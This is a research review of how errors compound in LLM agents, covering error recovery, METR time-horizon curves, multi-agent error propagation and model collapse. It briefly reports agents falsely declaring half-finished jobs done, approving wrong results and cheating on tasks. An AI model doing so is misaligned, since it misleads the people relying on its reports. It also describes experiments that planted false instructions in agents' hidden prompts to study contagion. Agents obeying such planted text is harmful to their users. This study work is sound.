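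Duan and colleagues found that recovering from an error can help an agent finish its task, though an agent that recovers may still fail. They also found that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type, an effect opposite to self-conditioning.

Weaker models recover much less. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79 percent of runs on one benchmark and 96 percent on another. It recovered from about 19 percent of its wrong steps and fixed every error in only 14 percent of the runs with errors. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied errors caused by faulty computer hardware. Depending on the model, agents recovered from 3.3 to 25.9 percent of the resulting malformed tool calls, either by noticing that the intended change had not happened or by comparing the call with the tool's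 required format.

Recovery of this kind depends on a signal that something is wrong, and even its placement matters. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same error text at different points in the conversation and got different next actions. Presenting the failure as a new user message, with the failed attempt left in place, raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 for those with 32 to 70 billion. This change made no measurable difference on a smaller set of tasks that mixed visible failures with silent data corruption.

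Some early mistakes are hard to recover from because nothing looks wrong for a long time. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. The model rarely reached the right answer after an early wrong turn when it chose each move by its immediate score. It made fewer early mistakes, and recovered from more of them, when it first simulated the moves that could follow. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning in general cannot plan. That seems too broad, because they define reasoning only as choosing each step by its immediate score, and a newer reasoning model can follow a line of thought, reject it and go back.

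To see how errors are spread over a run, Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the true state of the task at each step with the state that the agent's behavior implied. In simulated customer service for a shop, errors came in longer bursts than independent errors with the same average rate would. A model in which a run switches between a good and a bad state, like Miranda's model of runs on and off course, explained more of this pattern. In puzzles, longer tasks allowed larger bursts, but the bursts stayed bounded. In a simulated household, agents gave up false beliefs quickly but often gave up correct ones too.

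Bursts alone do not prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of a task would also produce them. In the shop simulation, task difficulty predicted later failure about as well as early signs of trouble did. The errors that Sinha and colleagues planted are better evidence of causation, because they chose where the errors went. To look for a similar effect in real agents, they also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20, 33 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as agents repeating the same fruitless search, but acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

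### Why reinforcement learning changes the picture

The quadratic limit comes from a gap between the situations in the training data and those that a model's own actions lead to. Reinforcement learning narrows this gap. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the steps of the better attempts more likely. Since the attempts include the model's own mistakes, the training also covers what to do after them. Researchers proposed this as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015.

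DAgger also trains on situations the learner itself gets into, but an expert supplies the right action. In reinforcement learning, the model has to discover how to recover from its mistakes. If it recovers from a certain mistake in 5 percent of attempts, those attempts score better and training makes the recovery more common, but training can't reinforce a recovery that never happens.

The most direct evidence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). The experimenters collected 191 partial runs that contained a failed tool call, about half from a model before reinforcement learning and half from the same model after it. They then had both versions take one further action from the end of each partial run. The trained version corrected the error 41.4 percent of the time, and the original 27.2 percent. Because both versions continued from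 the same runs, the difference cannot be due to one of them having made easier mistakes. Even the trained version usually failed to correct the error with that one action, though it might have done so later.

Recovery from errors also explains part of the advantage that models with a thinking mode have on some tasks. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), these models recovered from faulty reasoning two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, and on some tests they made more errors. On two other tests, they did better mainly because they made fewer errors. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher, 58.4 percent against 54.1.

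When a model trains on its own attempts at tasks it already does well, few of those attempts contain a mistake to recover from. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses this by starting some attempts from the opening part of a failed solution. The researchers tested the trained models by cutting wrong solutions to 131 math questions at points from 10 to 90 percent of their length and having each model continue 32 times from every cut. They report that the training improved recovery from misleading early steps.

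What a model learns about recovering from errors also depends on how training scores its attempts. If only the final result counts, an attempt that goes wrong and recovers gets the same score as a flawless one. An agent that can make irreparable mistakes needs training in which those mistakes lower the score. Otherwise, training gives it no incentive to avoid them more than other mistakes.

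## How success falls as tasks get longer

Experiments with running totals and planted errors isolate one effect at a time. The best-known evidence on how task length affects success in realistic work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR summarizes each model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

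### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps.

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear criterion for success that a program can check.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean, which gives very slow attempts less weight) becomes the task's length. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses estimates.
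3. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a falling curve to the agent's results and finds the length at which it crosses 50 percent.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the task's length, H is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals start without knowing the code, so a task that takes them two hours may take its regular developer much less. METR counts only work that people couldn't simply divide among themselves. Debugging a complex system counts as one long task because each fix reveals new problems, but a thousand separate one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks.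 Tasks that are long in this sense are the ones where compounding error could matter.

### The figures up to late 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it then grew faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

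By then, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models precisely. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its success rate drops. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

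METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

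The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the older data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

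### Ord's half-life

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a very simple account of why success falls with length. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, much as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life:

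P(success) = 0.5^(t/H)

If the chance of failure per minute is constant, an agent that completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks would complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

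If the hazard rate is constant, the 80 percent horizon is 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, according to the horizon formula of Sinha and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80 percent horizon is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the noise.

A constant hazard rate fits human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate implies a 6 percent success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 was a poor fit too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50 percent horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts an 80 percent horizon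 of 93 minutes.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for cases where the risk of failure changes over time. In terms of the 50 percent horizon, it is

P(success) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

The shape parameter, k, determines how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part wearing out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about 24 percent each time the amount of work completed doubles.

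Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. The estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply for workers who all have a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
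| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k therefore helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord changed his view and wrote that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an additional parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had stayed near 0.6 as models improved over the years, which meant that progress had stretched the curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape.

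The finding for long tasks doesn't depend on the Weibull curve, because METR's own curve also has a hazard rate that eventually falls. Data from real work also support it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026 and 35 percent of tasks twice as long. Under a constant hazard rate, the second figure would be about 21 percent. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent, and a constant rate would have put the second at about 5 percent.

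So a single half-life fitted to all of an agent's tasks underestimates how often the agent succeeds at long ones. It is less clear what we can infer from this about the agents.

### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

Hamilton takes the falling hazard to mean that models don't accumulate errors and even get better as they go on. The data aren't enough to show this, because they include how long each task takes people and how often the agent succeeded, but not when in a run it went wrong. A falling hazard can also come from differences between tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025.

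Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 80 percent and each hour of a hard one with probability 20 percent, however long it has been working. Its success rates are then:

- at one hour, (80 + 20)/2 = 50 percent
- at two hours, (64 + 4)/2 = 34 percent
- at four hours, about 21 percent
- at eight hours, about 8 percent

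These figures are almost the same as those for k = 0.6, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Among tasks the agent has not yet failed, the average chance of failure per hour falls from 50 percent in the first hour to 32 percent in the second and 24 percent in the third, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks and the remaining ones are mostly easy.

With 90 and 10 percent instead of 80 and 20, the success rates at two, four and eight hours are 41, 33 and 22 percent, close to the human curve. The human results combine people of different ability, which adds to the spread. The lower k for humans therefore need not come from better error correction, which is Hamilton's tentative explanation.

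METR's results show a large spread of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance of success on each task, only about 3 percent of the tasks would have given the same result in all six runs. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code for running finished models.

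The tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt are some evidence against an early interpretation of the time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often fail because they struggle to string actions together, more than because they lack the skills for single steps. An agent that fails all six attempts at a task probably lacks something the task requires, though it might also lose track at the same point every time.

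Length and difficulty are hard to separate. Hamilton acknowledges that they are "basically the same thing in the available data". If longer tasks tend to require harder ideas, success falls with length even for an agent that never makes a careless mistake. A mixture of tasks can also hide a hazard rate that rises within each task, as self-conditioning would cause. The running-total experiment avoids the problem of varying difficulty because every turn is equally hard, and the accuracy of models that answered without reasoning still fell. METR's curves show that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but they are weak evidence for or against compounding as the cause.

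### From 50 to 99 percent

The 50 percent horizon is the wrong figure for assessing the claim that these systems are unsafe. No company would keep an agent that misprices half its orders. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50 percent success does not address reliability at all, and that there are no data for 95 or 99 percent success.

The fitted curves differ most in this range. Ord calculates that the 99 percent horizon on the Weibull curve is one-twentieth of that on METR's curve. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, about a work week, the curves imply roughly the following 99 percent horizons.

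| Curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 2 minutes |
| Constant hazard | 35 minutes |
| METR's curve | 40 minutes |

These are extrapolations using curve shapes that fitted models up to early 2026, not measurements of any current model. The data don't favor one curve over the other. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven language models and METR's curve for seven others, and that the two nearly coincide between 20 and 80 percent success. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the 99 percent horizons as deeply uncertain.

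Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves by direct measurement at failure rates around 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR says it does not report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its setup, even a perfect agent scores 99 percent.

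METR expects the 99 percent horizon to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. If it does, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 16 months of progress. This uncertainty is modest for forecasting, but it matters a lot to a company deciding today whether an agent can handle half-hour tasks without review.

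A short 99 percent horizon would be better evidence of unreliability than of compounding, because an agent has little time to accumulate errors in a two-minute task. If it fails 1 percent of such tasks, most of the failures would probably come from tasks that it cannot do or that it misunderstands at the start, as with the discount in the pricing example.

### Where long tasks break down

Results from inside AI companies are much worse than those on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding benchmark estimates are, by his estimate, 41 and 33 times as long.

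Part of this gap comes from measuring task length by how long people take. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. That would still leave a gap of three or four times. His benchmark estimates are also extrapolated from a general capability score, not measured by METR. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than an automatic test. Calling the chart wrong goes too far, since it measures what it is meant to measure, but 80 percent success on well-specified benchmark tasks clearly doesn't carry over to everyday research work.

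*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that agents on long tasks typically fail by losing track of an earlier decision, drifting from their assigned goal, or declaring a half-finished job done. The first two failures fit the idea of compounding error, but stopping early takes only one misjudgment, and the work up to that point may be entirely correct.

Chen and colleagues also report that the limit is often the harness, the software around the model that runs its loop, stores its notes and retries failed steps. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from harnesses, code interpreters and verification rather than larger models. If he is right, the rising time horizon is good evidence about agents as complete systems but much weaker evidence about the neural networks inside them.

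## Errors passed from one model to another

In a multi-agent system, a model may do its own part correctly but start from another model's mistake. Consider a chain of five stages, each of which does its own part correctly 90 percent of the time. If no stage checks the one before it and their mistakes are independent, the final result is correct with probability 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. This is LeCun's formula with models in place of tokens. Without independence, the probability can range from 50 percent, if no two stages fail on the same input, to 90 percent, if all five fail on the same inputs.

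In a real chain, a later stage may also catch an error, ignore it or enlarge it. In the pricing example, an agent that drafts the offer could catch the wrong discount by opening the contract. An agent that only schedules the delivery never uses the discount, so the error doesn't affect its work. A third agent might enlarge the error by applying the 15 percent to all the customer's other orders. Catching errors makes a chain much more reliable. If every stage repairs half of the errors it receives and then does its own part as reliably as before, the five-stage chain succeeds 82 percent of the time, and adding more stages barely lowers that figure.

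Later models in a chain don't always check the work of earlier ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

### Entangled components

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes a related problem, which it calls "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A component that learns from another component's output adapts to that output, including its errors. Suppose one model underestimates delivery times by two days, and a second model, which sets the dates promised to customers, has learned to add two days. When engineers correct the first model, the promised dates become two days too late.

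The problem gets worse when a team that needs a slightly different version of a model trains a small second model to adjust the first one's output, and later a third to adjust the second's. Improving any one of them can then make the whole system less accurate, so engineers can't safely improve one model by itself. Sculley and colleagues recommend training the original model to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model. They also warn that other systems may use a model's output without its maintainers knowing, so the maintainers can't tell what a change will affect.

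This account rests on engineering experience and includes no measurements of how often such problems occur. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists both entanglement and stacked corrections among the known problems. Agents that exchange ordinary text are probably less tightly coupled, since most have not trained on each other's output. However, instructions and checks that developers tuned to one model's behavior can fail in the same way when they replace that model. Testing each component separately would not reveal this failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues for the same reason that checks on components cannot replace checks on the whole system.

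### Teams compared with single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a paper they later revised, compared teams of agents with single agents under controlled conditions. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using five architectures:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their results without comparing them.
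- **Centralized:** an orchestrator, itself an agent, assigns work to three others and checks what they return.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate over three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which also exchange some messages directly.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows how much the success rate of the best and worst teams differed from that of a single agent, averaged over models.

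| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
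| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

These are relative changes, so +80.8 percent means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3 percent.

The losses in Minecraft came mostly from unnecessary coordination, and errors passing between agents had little to do with them. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. Under a fixed token budget, the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for the task. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study company filings while others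 followed the news and the effects on operations.

### What the amplification factors measure

Kim and colleagues also report how much each architecture amplifies errors. The widely quoted figures are 17.2 for independent teams, which have no central check, and 4.4 for centralized ones. Single agents failed at 53.4 percent of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often, and the 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

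Kim and colleagues' figures are trace-level measures. They used execution traces, the records of the runs, to estimate how much extra work, counted in tokens, coordination failures caused. They also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, though their average success rates imply slightly lower values.

| Architecture | Average success | Trace-level factor | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
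|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

On individual benchmarks the ratio varies more, from 0.57 for centralized teams on financial analysis to 1.92 for independent teams in Minecraft.

The factor of 17.2 reflects mistakes that go straight into the combined result, not errors passed from one agent to the next, because independent agents exchange no messages. None of the five architectures is a one-way chain like the one at the start of this section. The trace-level factor showed no significant relationship with success after the analysis controlled for the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658).

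Error rates varied with the team's structure and the kind of error. Teams with some form of checking made on average 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 percent more. Centralized teams omitted needed context in 8.3 percent of cases, against a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 percent. But in hybrid teams the rate of accumulated rounding and unit mistakes rose to 26.4 percent, from a baseline of 20.9 to 24.1 percent.

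The paper's predictive model has a modest fit, explaining about 37 percent of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler model with only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model correctly predicts the best architecture for 87 percent of the held-out configurations. However, for each of three newer language models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best. Two of these language models, both from Google, even did better as independent teams than alone.

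Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, that they did not adapt the instructions to each model, and that their equation predicts absolute success rates poorly on a new kind of task. The ranking of architectures is therefore better supported than the exact numbers.

### Why teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories.

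| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking when something is unclear (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) |
| Task verification | 24% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

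These shares don't measure how often errors pass from one agent to another. The taxonomy has no type for inherited errors, so one would appear under its original cause, the check that missed it, or both. Many of the failures could also happen to a single agent, which can disobey instructions or stop too early. The results do support the claim that a team's arrangement matters, since Cemri and colleagues raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percent by changing the system's design while keeping the same underlying model.

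The shares are also less exact than they look, because a language model assigned most of the labels, though human experts developed the taxonomy. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that such models can disagree about why the same run failed, and that failed runs often finish without an error message. The labeled runs came from agents that shared a workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that agents working for different people, each with private information, can't fail in some of these ways but can fail in new ones. For example, an agent may fail another agent's user by serving its own faithfully.

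Among newer models, approving a wrong result is the failure that best distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), it occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94 and 50 percent, respectively, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this difference is expected, because a wrong final answer has usually been approved at some point in the run.

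### When an error spreads through a group

When agents read each other's messages over several rounds, an error can spread like an infection. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim. In each round, an agent adopts the claim with probability β from each agent it reads that already holds it, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

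β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of which agents read which, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue, measures how densely the group is connected. If every agent reads d others, ρ(A) equals d. Suppose every agent reads four others and β is 10 percent. If agents drop the claim 50 percent of the time, the number who hold it shrinks by about 10 percent per round and the error dies out. If they drop it 30 percent of the time, the number grows by about 10 percent per round.

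In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. Feedback therefore can't amplify an error, but the error can still reach the last agent. If each link has a 92 percent chance of passing an error on, the value Xie and colleagues fitted for a layered arrangement, an error by the first of five agents reaches the last about 72 percent of the time.

To test the model, they planted an outdated notice about a data source in the hidden instructions of the first agent in each of six popular frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted it, even where some agents were reviewers. The fitted value of δ was at most 2.5 percent, so agents almost never dropped the claim. In two frameworks with a manager agent directing the others, an error planted in the manager reached every agent, but one planted in a worker reached only 10 or 16 percent.

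The notice was plausible and came from instructions that models are trained to follow, so the agents had little reason to doubt it. An ordinary mistake in a message would probably spread less. Xie and colleagues also argue that delaying a correction does more harm, because a correction at the second message came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work and one at the sixth came after 3.9. But this measure counts work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately.

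Connections between agents can spread errors, but they also help agents correct each other. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models both effects. In the model, an error dies out if each mistaken agent convinces fewer than one other on average. In the paper's example, agents are right 65 percent of the time on their own, and each takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbors' answers. To be right 90 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbors, provided that the agents' errors are not correlated. With 16 neighbors and the example's rate of exposure per link, a mistaken agent convinces an average of 0.64 others if agents accept one claim in three, and 1.28 if they accept two in three. In the second case, no network can both reach 90 percent accuracy and ensure that errors die out.

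The conflict depends on how agents communicate. If an agent has a fixed amount of attention to divide among its recipients, adding recipients weakens each link, so the density of the network no longer affects whether an error starts to spread.

Niu and colleagues also ran six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. On average, 0.67 immediate neighbors accepted a planted false claim when each copy had two links, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which in every case was a third of the neighbors the claim reached. This share followed from the design. The model was given a stated reliability for each source and always accepted the more reliable one, and two of the six copies had private information less reliable than the false claim. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents to an error, but it doesn't measure how readily models accept false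 claims. Comparing it with the planted notice suggests that an error stops more easily when the receiving agents have good evidence of their own.

### When adding models reduces error

An added model can repair mistakes, but it can also spoil correct work. Let e be the error rate without it, c the share of errors it repairs, and f the share of correct results it spoils. The new error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

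Suppose a second model reviews the first model's output, correcting half of the errors and spoiling 2 percent of the correct results. An error rate of 10 percent then falls to 6.8 percent, but an error rate of 1 percent rises to about 2.5 percent. At these rates, the review reduces errors only if the initial error rate is above about 4 percent.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model GPT-5 nano solved 5 percent of the tasks alone and 35 percent in a centralized team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75 percent alone and 70 percent in such a team. Each result is based on 20 tasks, so the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a single task. They estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks, and this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked. They call it their most robust finding,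 but the test they cite shows only that tasks on which single agents do well are also easier for teams. The effect that represents the threshold is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The threshold is also probably this low because the budget was fixed, which left each team member with fewer steps than an agent working alone.

Adding critics can also remove correct answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting case in which agents that criticized each other's estimates abandoned a minority view that was right.

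Adding models is most likely to reduce error when the task divides into parts that agents can do separately, when a single agent often fails, and when the added model can use evidence that the others did not.

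## Models trained on data made by models

An error that passes between running agents usually ends when their job does. It can last much longer if it gets into training data, as the mistaken offer in the pricing example does through the company's archive. Errors also enter training data through mislabeled examples, such as a diseased scan that a doctor marks as healthy, and through text that developers collect from the web, where earlier models have written a growing share of the pages.

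### Data cascades

Bad data caused this kind of trouble before chatbots were common. In 2020, researchers at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as cancer detection and suicide prevention. Of these, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) used the term "data cascades" for compounding events in which a data problem causes harm later. Of those interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

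The interviewees described their own experience, and the researchers found them partly through professional networks and personal contacts. The 92 percent figure therefore shows that cascades were familiar to people in the field, but it doesn't show how often a data error leads to a failure. The study also predates the spread of model-written text, so it supports only the general claim that errors in data affect later stages of a system.

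### Model collapse in a bell curve

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when successive models are trained on earlier models' output. It happens even with a bell curve, whose only adjustable values are the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Take 100 samples from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and fit a new curve to them by calculating their mean and variance. Then draw 100 new samples from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, and repeat.

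The fitted variance is on average slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. For n samples, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n of the true value, or 99 percent here. Each generation inherits the shrinkage of the one before, so after 100 generations

expected variance = 0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent of the original

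Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance removes this shrinkage on average. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. The average across runs stays at 1 only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In the median run, the variance falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 generations.

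Rare cases vanish first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose a word occurs once in a large body of text, and a model learns the frequency of every word exactly. If the model then writes a new text of the same length, there is a 37 percent chance that the new text doesn't contain the word. If it doesn't, a next model that learns only from that text gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Suresh and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a word has disappeared.

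| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow in these simple models when there is plenty of data. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, the bell curve's expected variance after 100 generations would still be 99.99 percent of the original. Real neural networks also make errors that more samples don't remove, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible weights.

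### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on language models, published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation of the model. They ran the experiment five times and printed sample text up to generation 9.

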